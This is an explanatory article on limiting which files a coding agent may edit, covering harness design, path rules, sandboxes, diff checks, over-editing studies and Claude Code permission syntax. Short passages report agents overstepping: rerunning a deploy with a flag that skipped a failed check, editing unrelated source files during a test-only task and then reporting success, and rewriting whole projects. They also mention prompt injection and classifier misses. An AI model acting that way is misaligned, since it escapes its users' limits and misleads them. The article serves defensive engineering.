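# Restricting which files and paths a coding agent may edit

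## How a coding agent changes files, and where a limit can be placed

A coding agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it read and change a software project's files and run commands. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, and the agent chooses its own steps until it has finished. Some of those steps change files that the person never mentioned and would have preferred to leave alone. Developers can restrict which files and paths an agent may edit, and the effect depends largely on where the restriction is applied between the person's request and the disk.

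Programmers call the program around the model a harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses and defines the term as everything in an agent except the model. Harnesses range from Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool of about 100 lines of Python, to commercial products with a million lines. Commercial harnesses include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

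### An invented bug fix

Suppose a small online shop keeps its code in one repository. The function `parse_date()`, in `src/dates/parse.py`, turns text such as "2026-03-01 09:00" into a date and time, but raises an error when the text includes a time zone, as in "2026-03-01 09:00+02:00". A developer opens a terminal in the repository, starts an agent and types "make `parse_date()` accept time zones". The directory where the agent starts, here the whole repository, is its workspace.

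The fix goes in `parse.py`, and the team expects a test with every fix, so `tests/dates/test_parse.py` has to change too. The task also needs an edit to `src/orders/export.py` that the developer did not foresee. The repaired function, unlike the old one, returns times with a time zone, and `export.py` compares them with a cutoff time that has none. Python raises an error when a program checks which of two such times is earlier, so the order export and one of the repository's tests fail until somebody changes `export.py`.

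An unrestricted agent makes these edits and carries on. It tidies `src/dates/format.py`, adds a paragraph to `README.md`, and rewrites `strip_ordinal()`, a helper in `parse.py` that turns "3rd" into "3" and is unrelated to time zones.

| File | Edit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `src/dates/parse.py` | `parse_date()` accepts time zones | needed |
| `tests/dates/test_parse.py` | new test for time zones | needed |
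| `src/orders/export.py` | cutoff time gets a zone | needed, unforeseen |
| `src/dates/format.py` | tidying | collateral |
| `README.md` | new paragraph | collateral |
| `src/dates/parse.py` | `strip_ordinal()` rewritten | collateral |

A collateral change is one that was neither requested nor needed for the task. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) defines "needed" so that a program can check it. The program splits the agent's finished patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, reverts one block at a time and reruns the task's tests. If the tests still pass, the block counts as unneeded. In the shop's repository, reverting the edit to `export.py` makes a test fail, while reverting any of the collateral edits leaves the tests passing.

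Tests don't cover everything, though, and a block may still serve the developer's purpose even if the tests pass without it. On one benchmark, the task tests alone marked 33% of the code blocks in human developers' own patches as unneeded. Goel and colleagues therefore treat the share of unneeded blocks as an upper bound on true excess. The team wants the new test in `test_parse.py`, for example, even though reverting it breaks nothing. A person has to settle the doubtful cases, which may include the `README.md` paragraph, since some maintainers would be glad to keep it.

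### From the request to the disk

A language model only produces text. To use a tool, which is a function that the harness offers, it writes a request containing the function's name and arguments. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, the harness then extracts the request from the model's response, runs the function and puts the result into the next prompt.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex runs. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, tool definitions and the conversation so far. The model returns either a tool call or a final message to the user. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the final message.

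For the `parse_date()` task the loop might run as follows, which is close to the sequence that Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives for a request to fix failing tests:

1. The model requests a search for `parse_date`. The harness runs it and returns the matching lines.
2. The model requests the contents of `parse.py`, and the harness returns them.
3. The model requests an edit to `parse.py`. The harness checks whether its settings permit the edit, then writes the new text to disk.
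4. The model requests a run of the test suite. The harness starts the test program as a separate process, and the failure in `export.py` comes back as text.
5. The model requests an edit to `export.py`, then another test run, and so on until the tests pass.

Teaching slides from UT Austin divide each step a coding agent takes into three layers: the model chooses the step, the harness checks policy and routes the call to a tool, and the operating system runs the process. The disk does not change until the harness acts. An outside limit on the agent is possible because every change has to pass through software that the model does not control.

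### Two routes to the same file

In step 3 the model used an editing tool, a built-in function of the harness that creates or changes a named file. Claude Code's version replaces one string in a file with another, and the old string must occur exactly once. Because the call names the file, the harness can enforce a path limit by comparing the path with a list before it writes anything.

Step 4 went through the shell, the command line through which an agent runs programs. Codex's shell tool takes a command, a working directory and a timeout, none of which specifies which files the command will change. A test run usually leaves the source files unchanged, but a code formatter run over `src/dates/` may rewrite `format.py` along with `parse.py`. The harness would have only the program's name and a directory beforehand.

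An agent can make the same collateral change through its editing tools or through the shell. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a help page for the university's users, warns that a control over one does not automatically cover the other. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a rule that denies edits to a path applies to the editing tools and to some shell commands that the harness recognises, such as the text-editing program `sed`, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself. Mini-SWE-Agent has no editing tools, so the model makes every edit through the shell, and a rule on editing tools would have no effect.

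The workspace doesn't prevent collateral changes either, because every edit in the table above lies inside it. It defines which project the agent works on. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can access files in the starting directory and below it, access files elsewhere with the user's permission, and run any command that the user could run.

### Five places for a limit

The easiest limit to add is an instruction to change only what the task requires, placed in the prompt or in a project file that the harness adds to the prompt. Nothing outside the model enforces it. Six of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues read have built-in instructions of this kind, although OpenAI has dropped them from its newer Codex prompts. Barbaste and colleagues rightly call prompt text "a behavioral wish, not a mechanism". In OpenCode, an open-source harness, the description of the editing tool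 says that the tool will reject edits to files the model has not read, but the code contains no such check. Evidence on whether instructions work is mixed. In earlier studies that Goel and colleagues cite, telling a model to preserve existing code reduced unnecessary edits to single functions, but asking for minimal patches barely helped across whole repositories.

A check in the tool is firmer than an instruction in the prompt, because the harness enforces it before running the call. The developer writes path rules, which are patterns over file paths, each with a verdict of allow, ask or deny. According to Anthropic, prompts shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows. A rule that denies edits to `format.py` stops an editing tool from tidying it, however the model interprets the request, but does not stop the formatter from changing it.

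To stop the formatter as well, the developer needs a sandbox, a limit that the operating system enforces while the process runs, however the command was worded. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, programs that a command starts in Codex, such as `git` or a test runner, inherit the same boundaries. Coverage differs between harnesses. Codex's sandbox applies to built-in file operations as well as commands. Claude Code's applies to shell commands and the processes they start, but Anthropic states that the editing tools run outside it, so a developer there also needs path rules. Neither sandbox covers MCP servers, which are separate programs that give the agent extra tools. Several of the eleven harnesses, including Aider and OpenCode, ship without a sandbox.

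A developer can also leave the decision to a person. The harness shows an approval prompt and holds the action until someone allows or refuses it. In principle, a person can tell that `export.py` belongs to the task and `format.py` does not, a distinction that a fixed list cannot make. But people stop checking, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the prompts. In plan mode, the person reads and approves a proposal before the agent edits anything.

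Claude Code also no longer asks for approval of each edit by default. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onward. In auto mode, a classifier (a second model that judges proposed actions) reviews most actions in place of the user. When Anthropic introduced this mode, it said that edits inside the project directory skip the classifier because people can review them through version control. If that is still true, an agent could make every edit in the table with an editing tool without asking anyone for approval.

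For that reason, the most important place for a limit is the last one, a check of the finished diff, which is the line-by-line record of what changed. A reviewer can enforce the limit, or a script can block the merge when a changed path is outside the permitted set. This check works however the agent made the change, provided that version control tracks the file. However, a path check does not assess the contents of a permitted file, and attempts to automate that judgement have had mixed results. Goel and colleagues asked models to justify each block of their own diffs and drop what they could not justify. About 66% of the dropped blocks were unneeded, but the models found only 36% of the unneeded code. Reverting every block that the agent's own tests and the existing tests did not need in order to pass removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the reverted blocks were needed,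 and 11% of the patches no longer solved the task.

### What the limit is for

How strong a limit has to be depends on why the agent might cross it. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it understands the goal but oversteps it, it misjudges what an action will affect, hostile text in a file or web page redirects it (prompt injection), or the model pursues a goal of its own. In the first two cases the agent is still working on the user's task and the limit only has to keep it there, but in the last two the limit has to contain an agent that is working on something else.

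A limit that only has to keep a well-meaning agent on task can miss some edits. Nobody is trying to make the agent edit `format.py`, so restricting the ways it usually edits files should stop much of the unrequested tidying. Any edits that get through appear in the diff and can be reverted. Anthropic applies a similar standard to its classifier, which let through 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. The company calls that a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission prompts, but arguably a step back for people who read each one carefully.

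An agent can try to get around a block even when it means no harm. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a deploy command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with a flag that skipped the check. Similarly, an agent that cannot change `format.py` with an editing tool might try the shell instead, even with no attacker involved.

Containing a misled agent is harder because the attacker chooses the method and can try again, and one success may be enough. The same classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. That rate is low for accidents, but a persistent attacker could exploit it. Edits may not be the main danger, since an attacker may want to read authentication keys and send them elsewhere. Containment therefore requires limits on reading and network access as well as writing, enforced for every tool the agent can use, so a rule against editing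 `README.md` contributes almost nothing to it.

The main purpose of restricting edits by path is to keep a well-meaning agent within its task. The fair test is how many edits like those to `format.py`, `README.md` and `strip_ordinal()` the restriction stops while still allowing the one to `export.py`.

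## How much unrequested change a file boundary can catch

A path limit allows or blocks edits to a whole file. In the shop's repository, it can block the tidying of `format.py` and the new paragraph in `README.md`, since the time-zone fix needs neither file. It cannot block the rewrite of `strip_ordinal()`, because that helper is in `parse.py`, and an agent allowed to fix `parse_date()` can also change everything else in that file. The value of a path limit therefore depends on where agents make their unrequested edits. The evidence is incomplete, but it suggests that most unneeded code goes into files the task has to change anyway. Documentation, leftover new files and the occasional rewrite of a whole project fall outside those files, where a path limit can block them.

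### What agents add to a working patch

The largest body of evidence comes from a Microsoft study by Goel and colleagues, which examined 7,660 patches that 18 models produced in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a terminal harness. Every patch had passed its task's tests, so the study doesn't cover failed runs. Of these patches, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks. The other 932 came from DeepSWE, whose 113 tasks are longer, cover five programming languages and mostly involve adding new features.

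The researchers graded each block with the revert-and-retest method described earlier, counting a new file as one block. Reverting an agent's test edits cannot change the result, because SWE-bench resets test files before grading. Goel and colleagues therefore group all these ungraded test edits with the unneeded blocks as "extra edits", so an extra edit is not necessarily unwanted.

| Kind of extra edit | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
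|---|---|---|
| Tests | 61% | 26% |
| Code | 21% | 58% |
| Documentation | 13% | 12% |
| Comments, formatting and the rest | 5% | 4% |

Agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified are larger than the human developers' patches mainly because of changes to test files. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. Outside test files, it changed only 1.09 times as many, and fewer than the developers if only code is counted.

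In the average patch on that benchmark, 11% of the code blocks were unneeded. The figure is low partly because more than half of the patches contain a single code block, which is needed by definition. Of all the blocks in these patches combined, about 26% were unneeded. For the developers' own patches, the average per patch is 14%, and the combined figure is the 33% mentioned earlier. On DeepSWE, the per-patch averages are 20% for agents and 21.5% for developers.

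Agents therefore seem to leave about as much untested code behind as people do, although the comparison depends on the standard. Judged by the task tests alone, 11 of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers on SWE-bench Verified, and three Gemini Flash models left more. Goel and colleagues also used a stricter standard, under which an untested block doesn't count as unneeded if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. The share of unneeded code then falls to 3% for developers and 7.5% for agents. That standard favours developers because their own patch defines the right behaviour.

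Most of the unneeded code changes how the program behaves, so a reviewer cannot safely skip it. Goel and colleagues had a model write short scripts that called the changed code, then ran them with and without each of 3,559 unneeded blocks. In 89% of cases the program behaved differently, for example by raising or swallowing an error on some nearby input. For 35.5% of the blocks, the developer's patch behaved like the agent's full patch, which suggests that the agent had handled a case the tests overlooked. For 44.6%, the developer's patch behaved like the version without the block, so the agent had changed something that the developer had left alone.

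### Other files, or other lines in the same file

How much of this code a path limit would stop depends on how many of the unneeded blocks are in files that the task did not require. Goel and colleagues publish no such count for code, in the main text or the appendices. The closest figure they give is that 2,607 of 14,591 code blocks (18%) lay outside every function that the developer's patch had touched.

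This 18% is not the share that a path limit would catch, because a function the developer left alone may be in the same file as one the developer changed. For example, a rewrite of `strip_ordinal()` counts as outside the developer's functions, but a path rule can't block it without also blocking the fix in the same file.

The same comparison does give an upper bound, however. Of the 3,753 blocks that the tests marked as unneeded, 57% were inside functions that the developer had also modified. A path limit would have allowed those blocks, because the developer's solution also changed those files. At most 43% of the unneeded blocks could have been in other files. The true share is probably well below that, because some of the 43% must be neighbours in the same files, like `strip_ordinal()`.

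Goel and colleagues' data on when the agents wrote the code supports the same conclusion. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code on SWE-bench Verified while writing their intended fix. They wrote only 154 of 3,987 unneeded blocks while exploring or debugging. Forgotten debugging prints and experiments, which might be scattered around a repository, hardly ever remain in a patch that passes. It therefore seems reasonable to expect much of the unneeded code to be close to the fix.

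A path limit may catch a smaller share of unrequested changes on large tasks, where, to judge by DeepSWE, more of those changes are code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, report that the SWE-bench Verified tasks they used involve changes to 1.18 files on average, against 5.22 for SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of larger tasks. If a task needs only one file, every other file in the repository can be off limits, but if it needs five, the agent can do unrequested work in any of the five without crossing the boundary. The smaller share on large tasks is an inference from these file counts, and nobody appears to have measured it.

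Goel and colleagues' figures also show that a boundary can be too tight. The patches needed roughly 1,000 of the 2,607 blocks outside the developer's functions to pass the tests. In those cases the agent had solved the problem differently from the developer, so limiting edits to the developer's functions would have broken a working patch. A file boundary is looser and would prevent fewer of these edits, but `export.py` shows how it could still prevent one that matters.

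### The price of barring tests and documentation

Documentation is the easiest kind of unrequested change for a file boundary to catch. Goel and colleagues classify a block as documentation if its file is in a documentation directory, has an ending such as `.md` or `.rst`, or is a changelog or something similar. A path rule can match all of these. The team has to decide whether to block them, since some projects expect a changelog entry with every fix.

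Tests are nearly as easy to name and make up a much larger share of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified, where 81.5% of the agents' patches edit a test file. A rule that denied edits under `tests/` would remove more lines from the typical diff than any other single rule. It would also remove something useful. To see how useful, Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in the patched code of 271 tasks and ran several sets of tests against them:

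- The tests that already existed in the same files caught 46% of the bugs.
- The tests that agents had added caught 68%.
- The benchmark's own tests for the task caught 77%.

The agents' new or strengthened tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed, about 5% of the total. A team that bars agents from editing tests to keep diffs small loses much of that protection, unless someone else writes the tests.

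Some of the added tests are worth less than these figures suggest. In patches with both test edits and unneeded code, 38% of the test blocks referred to names found only in the unneeded code. If the agent that rewrote `strip_ordinal()` had also added a test for its new behaviour, a developer who later restored the old helper would see the test fail and might conclude that the rewrite was deliberate.

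A narrower limit, which allows `tests/dates/test_parse.py` but no other test file, avoids the worst of the harm but also catches little unrequested change. Goel and colleagues break down only test edits by file. Of 11,640 test blocks, 9,617 were in files that the benchmark resets before it applies the developers' tests, and 2,023 (17%) were in other test files. Agents evidently put most of their tests in the same files as the developers.

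### How often agents stray from narrow tasks

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, gave agents tasks so narrow that almost any other change counts as a violation, then checked what else had changed. Their benchmark contains 7,427 short tasks from 115 repositories, in three families. In code generation, the agent fills in a function whose body the researchers removed. In file management, it deletes a file or moves a function to another file. In system interaction, it runs or tests a function and should leave the repository's existing files unchanged.

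They tested a sample of 1,000 tasks on each of ten combinations of harness and model. Three open-source harnesses (OpenHands, smolagents and Agno) each ran with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B, and Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models all date from 2025, so the rates describe weaker systems than those Goel and colleagues studied. The rates are better evidence of where agents stray than of how often current agents do.

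For each kind of violation, the table gives the lowest and highest share of runs among the ten combinations.

| Violation | Code generation | File management | System interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated existing file modified | 0–3.2% | 0–21.5% | 0–30% |
| Unrequested file created | 0–10.3% | 0–6.5% | 2.5–79% |
| File wrongly deleted | 0–0.5% | 3.5–24% | 0–3.5% |
| Other code changed in a target file | 0.2–21.5% | 3.5–17.5% | 0–3.5% |
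| "Body change" in the target function | 2.2–59.3% | 3.5–38% | 0–3.5% |

Code generation is the family closest to the shop's bug fix. The agents rarely touched unrelated files in these tasks, but they more often changed other code in the target file, as in the `strip_ordinal()` rewrite. The fourth row shows the rates for this second kind of change, which reached 21.5% for smolagents with Qwen3-Coder. Claude Code modified an unrelated file in only 1% of runs and other code in the target file in only 0.2%.

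The 59% for "body change" is the share of runs in which OpenHands with GPT-5 altered the description at the top of the function it was completing, which Python programmers call the docstring. Do and colleagues compare only the docstring because in code generation the agent is supposed to write the function's body. A maintainer may well object to an altered docstring, but it isn't a change to unrelated code.

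For file management tasks, the measure compares the whole function, because moving a function should leave it unchanged. The average in the table understates the problem, because two of the four kinds of task only delete files and so show no body changes. On the two kinds that move a function, OpenHands with GPT-5 changed the function in 76% of runs. A path limit would have missed all of these changes, since the agent had to edit both the old file and the new one. The task-specific file policies that Do and colleagues tried had the same limitation, because they could not restrict edits inside an authorised file.

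Path limits would catch more among the modified and created files, which Do and colleagues detected by comparing the repository before and after each run. In one run, smolagents with Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked only to test a function in a library called boto. It changed two existing source files, `compat.py` and `plugin.py`, to get around a compatibility problem, then reported that the test had succeeded. A rule against editing source files would have blocked both changes.

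The high rates of file creation come largely from requests to test a function. With GPT-5, smolagents left an unrequested file in 81% of runs when asked to test a function, but in only 1% when asked to execute one. Do and colleagues do not count temporary files that the agent removes before it finishes, so a developer would find these files in the repository afterwards. Whether they are collateral is debatable, since someone who asks for a test may welcome a test file. A path limit can catch them only if it covers new files as well as existing ones.

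In one kind of task, the agent had to find and delete a foreign file that researchers had placed in a package. In 92% of those runs, GPT-5 in smolagents deleted a file it should have kept. A path limit could have prevented this only if somebody had already identified the foreign file, which was what the agent was supposed to do.

Do and colleagues argue that the harness affects these violations as much as the model does. Gemini 2.5 Flash modified unrelated files in 30% of system interaction runs in OpenHands, 11% in smolagents and 2% in Agno. Goel and colleagues found that the average share of needed code changed by less than two percentage points when they ran the same models on the same tasks in Claude Code, Codex or another Copilot agent instead of Copilot CLI. The two results are compatible, because the choice of harness may affect how often an agent edits unrelated files without much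 affecting how much surplus code it writes in a successful fix.

Limiting unneeded changes within a file requires a tool that edits only part of it. Do and colleagues gave agents five tools, including one that replaces the body of a named function and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, unneeded changes to function bodies fell from 11.9% to 4.7% of runs in smolagents and from 16.9% to 9.6% in OpenHands. But in smolagents, the share of runs that failed to do what the user asked rose from 32% to 53%, according to a model that acted as judge. The OpenHands agents could still use the ordinary editor and the shell, which don't limit edits to one function.

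### When an agent rewrites the whole project

The unrequested changes described so far affected only one or two files. Xu and Wu (2026) recorded much larger ones in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file, the project file that a harness adds to the prompt, contradicted the code. In one project, the file specified `print()`, but every existing module used Python's logging functions. They then asked Claude Code and Codex to add a feature, describing only the behaviour they wanted.

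In 20 of its 80 runs under these conditions, Codex rewrote existing code to match the instruction file. Xu and Wu counted a run as a rewrite if it removed at least 20 lines from existing Python files. The median was 198 lines removed from nine files. Since each project had only three to eight working modules, the typical rewrite must have reached most of the project and probably some of its tests. When Xu and Wu restored the original tests after each run, the tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one run, the agent had replaced a list of named values called `Column` with plain strings, so the tests could no longer import it.

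These runs are the best case for a path limit. Codex had full access to the disk, and a limit that allowed only the files the feature needed would have stopped most of the rewrite, even though the agent treated the rewrite as following the team's rules. But the rate of 20 in 80 is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work, because Xu and Wu built four or five contradictions into every project. All the rewrites came from 12 of the 40 projects, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced none.

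A path limit would not have changed the new code. Across both agents, 90% of the choices between the two conventions followed the outdated file, and those choices were in code that the agents had to write. Xu and Wu addressed both problems by adding a sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code where code and documentation disagree. The rewrites stopped, and 91% of the choices then matched the code. Although nothing enforces that instruction, it worked better for this cause of collateral change than a boundary could have.

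### What a path limit reaches in the shop's repository

The table applies these findings to the `parse_date()` fix. It adds two changes to the earlier example, a leftover script and a change to how `parse_date()` itself handles errors, because both kinds occur in the studies.

| Collateral change | Can a path limit stop it? | What else the limit may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying `format.py` | Yes | A later fix that does need `format.py` |
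| New paragraph in `README.md` | Yes | Documentation that maintainers want |
| Leftover script in a new file | Yes, if the limit covers new files | A new test file that the team wants |
| Surplus tests in `test_parse.py` | Only by closing the file | The test that the team expects |
| Rewrite of `strip_ordinal()` | Only by closing `parse.py` | The fix itself |
| `parse_date()` returns nothing for bad input instead of raising an error | Only by closing `parse.py` | The fix itself |

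A path limit could block two of the three collateral edits in the original example. That is a higher share than the studies suggest for code, and one of the two edits is to documentation. A path limit should keep an agent out of finished modules, documentation or generated files, provided that it also covers the shell. It should do little to stop an agent from rewriting too much of the file it is fixing.

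The changes in the last row may do the most harm. Patel and colleagues had agents reimplement functions that a developer had written, and kept the versions that passed the existing tests. An agent then tried to resolve a further issue twice, starting once from the agent's version and once from the developer's. They analysed the 405 cases in which only one of the two attempts succeeded. If the first agent had changed how the code checked its input or handled errors, the odds that the successful attempt was the one on the developer's code were 1.83 times as high. The models were again from an earlier generation, and a judging model could trace only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a change. A file boundary could not have caught these changes, because they were inside the functions the agent had been told to write. They had also passed the tests, so the main chance of finding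 them is a careful reading of the diff.

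## Writing path rules for the editing tools

A developer can stop an agent from editing `format.py` and `README.md` by writing path rules, which the harness checks before an editing tool changes anything on disk. Claude Code is a useful example because Anthropic documents its rules in detail, including their gaps. Anthropic revises the rules often, so anyone who copies a rule based on the documentation from October and November 2026 should check it against the current version.

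### The form of a rule

Rules go in a JSON settings file, in three lists called `allow`, `ask` and `deny`. An allow rule lets a tool call run without approval, an ask rule makes Claude Code prompt the user, and a deny rule blocks the call. Each rule consists of a tool's name and, for files, a path pattern in parentheses, as in `Edit(/src/dates/format.py)`.

An `Edit` rule applies to every built-in tool that edits files. Claude Code also has a `Write` tool, which can create files. It accepts a deny rule such as `Write(/src/dates/format.py)` but never matches edits against it, so the rule doesn't protect the file.

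A deny rule for `Read` also blocks the `Edit` and `Write` tools on the same path, which suits a file of passwords. A deny rule for `Edit` is better for `format.py`, because the agent may need to read that module to fix the one next to it.

### Which rule decides

Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. According to Anthropic, a rule's specificity doesn't affect this order. If the deny list contains `Edit(/tests/**)` and the allow list contains `Edit(/tests/dates/test_parse.py)`, the agent cannot edit `test_parse.py`.

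When no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode, which sets what the agent may do without asking. The table covers ordinary files inside the workspace and excludes plan mode.

| Permission mode | Edit that no rule matches | Effect of an allow rule for edits |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks | Removes the prompt |
| `acceptEdits` | Goes through | None |
| auto | Goes through | None |
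| `dontAsk` | Claude Code refuses | Permits the edit |
| `bypassPermissions` | Goes through | None |

Anthropic confirms that edits inside the workspace skip the classifier in auto mode. A developer who lists `parse.py` under `allow` and nothing under `deny` therefore hasn't restricted any edits. Deny rules apply in every mode, and ask rules still produce a prompt in auto mode.

Allow and deny rules each have an exception. An allow rule in a settings file doesn't pre-approve writes to paths that Claude Code treats as protected, such as `.git` and its own settings directory, `.claude`. In some setups, a mod (an add-on that the user installs) can approve a call that a deny rule blocks. By default, a mod can't do this on a machine with settings managed by an organisation, or in a session that uses a Team or Enterprise login.

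### Where a pattern starts

The patterns follow the syntax of `.gitignore`, the file that tells the version control program Git which files to ignore. `*` matches within one directory name or file name, and `**` matches across directories. A pattern's first characters set the directory where matching starts.

| Pattern starts with | Matching starts at | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `//` | the root of the file system | `Edit(//srv/shop/README.md)` |
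| `~/` | the user's home directory | `Edit(~/shop/README.md)` |
| `/` | a directory that depends on the settings file | `Edit(/README.md)` |
| `./` or a name | the current directory | `Edit(./README.md)` |

A single leading slash causes the most trouble because it looks like an absolute path to anyone who uses Linux or macOS, but absolute paths in these rules start with two slashes. In a project's settings files, the single slash stands for the session's primary working directory, normally the directory where the developer started Claude Code. In the user's personal settings file, it stands for `~/.claude`, where that file is stored. In May 2026 Anthropic still described such patterns as relative to the project root and did not distinguish between settings files, so rules based on that description may point to the wrong place.

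A bare file name matches at any depth, so `Edit(format.py)` in the deny list blocks every `format.py` under the current directory, even an unrelated one in `src/orders/`. A pattern with a single directory name, such as `Edit(tests/**)`, covers only the `tests` directory directly under the current one when it is an allow rule, but as a deny or ask rule it covers `tests` directories at any depth, including those in third-party code copied into the repository. Anthropic documents no such difference for patterns that start with a slash, so `Edit(/tests/**)` is the safer form in a shared file.

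A symbolic link is a file name that points to another file. A deny rule applies if either the link or its target matches, while an allow rule applies only if both do.

### Which settings file wins

A rule can come from several places. From highest to lowest precedence, Anthropic lists them as follows:

1. Managed settings, which an organisation deploys to its members' machines.
2. Settings passed on the command line for one session.
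3. `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project, for one developer's own use.
4. `.claude/settings.json` in the project, which the team shares through version control.
5. `~/.claude/settings.json`, which applies to all of one user's projects.

For a setting with a single value, such as the starting permission mode, Claude Code uses the value from the highest-ranked source. For path rules, it merges the lists from all the files and checks deny rules before ask and allow rules, so a deny rule in the lowest-ranked file overrides an allow rule in the highest. If a team's shared file bans editing `README.md`, a developer can't lift the ban through a personal file, and someone has to change the shared file instead.

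Claude Code applies allow rules from a repository's shared file only after the user accepts a dialog asking whether to trust the folder, but deny and ask rules take effect regardless. It looks for the shared file only in the directory where the session starts, so a developer who starts the agent in `src/` gets none of the shared rules stored at the top of the repository.

Mistakes in the file can also remove a limit. Claude Code skips a malformed rule, keeps the rest, and reports the problem when an interactive session starts. An unattended run shows no dialog, and if a project or user file contains invalid JSON, the run generally continues without that file. The command `/permissions` lists every active rule with the file it came from, and `claude doctor` lists the entries that Claude Code rejected.

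### Four edits in the shop's repository

Suppose the shop's team wants the agent to work freely on dates, to ask before it touches orders, and to leave the `README.md` alone. The shared file at the top of the repository contains these rules:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Edit(/src/dates/**)", "Edit(/tests/dates/**)"],
    "ask": ["Edit(/src/orders/**)"],
    "deny": ["Edit(/README.md)"]
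  }
}
```

The developer fixing `parse_date()` also wants to protect `format.py`, but doesn't want to impose that on colleagues. She adds a rule to her personal file, `~/.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Edit(/src/dates/format.py)"]
  }
}
```

She starts Claude Code at the top of the repository, in Manual mode, and has already trusted the folder. The agent then requests four edits:

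1. **`src/dates/parse.py`.** No deny or ask rule matches. The allow rule for `src/dates/` does, so the edit runs without a prompt. A rewrite of `strip_ordinal()` would run the same way.
2. **`src/orders/export.py`.** The ask rule matches, and Claude Code shows a prompt. The developer sees that the cutoff time needs a zone and approves.
3. **`README.md`.** The deny rule matches, and Claude Code refuses the new paragraph.
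4. **`src/dates/format.py`.** The developer expects a refusal, but her rule is in her personal file, where the single slash stands for `~/.claude`. It protects `~/.claude/src/dates/format.py`, which doesn't exist. The team's allow rule matches instead, and the agent tidies the file without a prompt.

The four outcomes would be the same in auto mode. She can fix the rule by writing the path from her home directory, as in `Edit(~/shop/src/dates/format.py)`, or by moving the rule unchanged into `.claude/settings.local.json`, where the leading slash stands for the directory she started in. Either way, the deny rule then overrides the team's allow rule for the same file.

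A user who wants fewer prompts can sometimes approve an action for longer than one call. When she chooses not to be asked again about a shell command, Anthropic's Claude Code normally saves a permanent rule in the project's local file. Approval of file edits lasts only until the session ends, so permission granted for one bug fix carries over to later tasks in the same session but not to a new session the next day.

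### Allowlist or denylist

A denylist allows edits to files that its rules don't mention, while an allowlist blocks them. If the agent decides to tidy `src/payments/refund.py`, which none of the shop's rules mention, a denylist lets the unwanted edit through. With an allowlist, the harness refuses that edit, but it also refuses edits to `export.py`, which the task needs and the developer did not foresee.

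A denylist works best for files that a team can name in advance, such as documentation, generated code and finished modules. It would probably not have blocked the edits to `compat.py` and `plugin.py` that Do and colleagues recorded, since few teams would think to list those files.

In auto mode, a deny list is enough to let Claude Code edit any file except the ones listed. Limiting it to only certain files takes more work. Denying everything and then allowing a few paths doesn't work, because an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule.

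The most direct solution is `dontAsk` mode, which the developer sets at startup with `--permission-mode dontAsk`. Claude Code then refuses every call that would otherwise cause a prompt, so the allow rules become a real allowlist. The mode also turns ask rules into refusals, so in the shop's repository the agent could not edit `export.py` unless someone moved it to the allow list. The agent can still read files, but shell commands are also restricted, so it can't run the tests without a rule such as `Bash(pytest *)`. Anthropic recommends the mode for automated pipelines, where nobody is present to answer a prompt. From version 2.1.302 onward, unattended runs started with `claude -p` have a similar default. They start in Manual mode and refuse any call that needs approval unless a rule or script grants it.

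A developer who wants to stay in auto mode can write exceptions inside the deny list itself. A pattern that starts with `!` removes paths from the deny rules listed before it:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Edit(*.py)",
      "Edit(!src/dates/parse.py)",
      "Edit(!tests/dates/test_parse.py)"
    ]
  }
}
```

In a session at the top of the repository, these rules should block edits to every Python file except the two named. They don't cover `README.md`, because the first pattern matches only Python files. Widening that pattern to whole directories doesn't work either. Anthropic warns that an exception cannot unblock a file inside a directory that a rule blocks as a whole, so `Edit(src/**)` would block edits to `parse.py` despite any later exception. An exception also has no effect on rules from another settings file, or on patterns that start with `/`, `~/` or `//`.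 This approach is workable for protecting one type of file but awkward for writing a general allowlist.

### Hooks, for conditions that a pattern cannot state

A path pattern can't restrict edits based on the time, the branch or the content of the edit. Claude Code hooks, which are commands that run at set points in a session, can check these conditions. A `PreToolUse` hook runs before a tool call and can block it.

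Claude Code passes the hook a JSON description of the call, including the tool's name and arguments. The hook responds with an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. According to Anthropic, an exit code of 0 leaves the call to the usual rules. An exit code of 2 blocks the call, and the model receives the script's error output as the reason.

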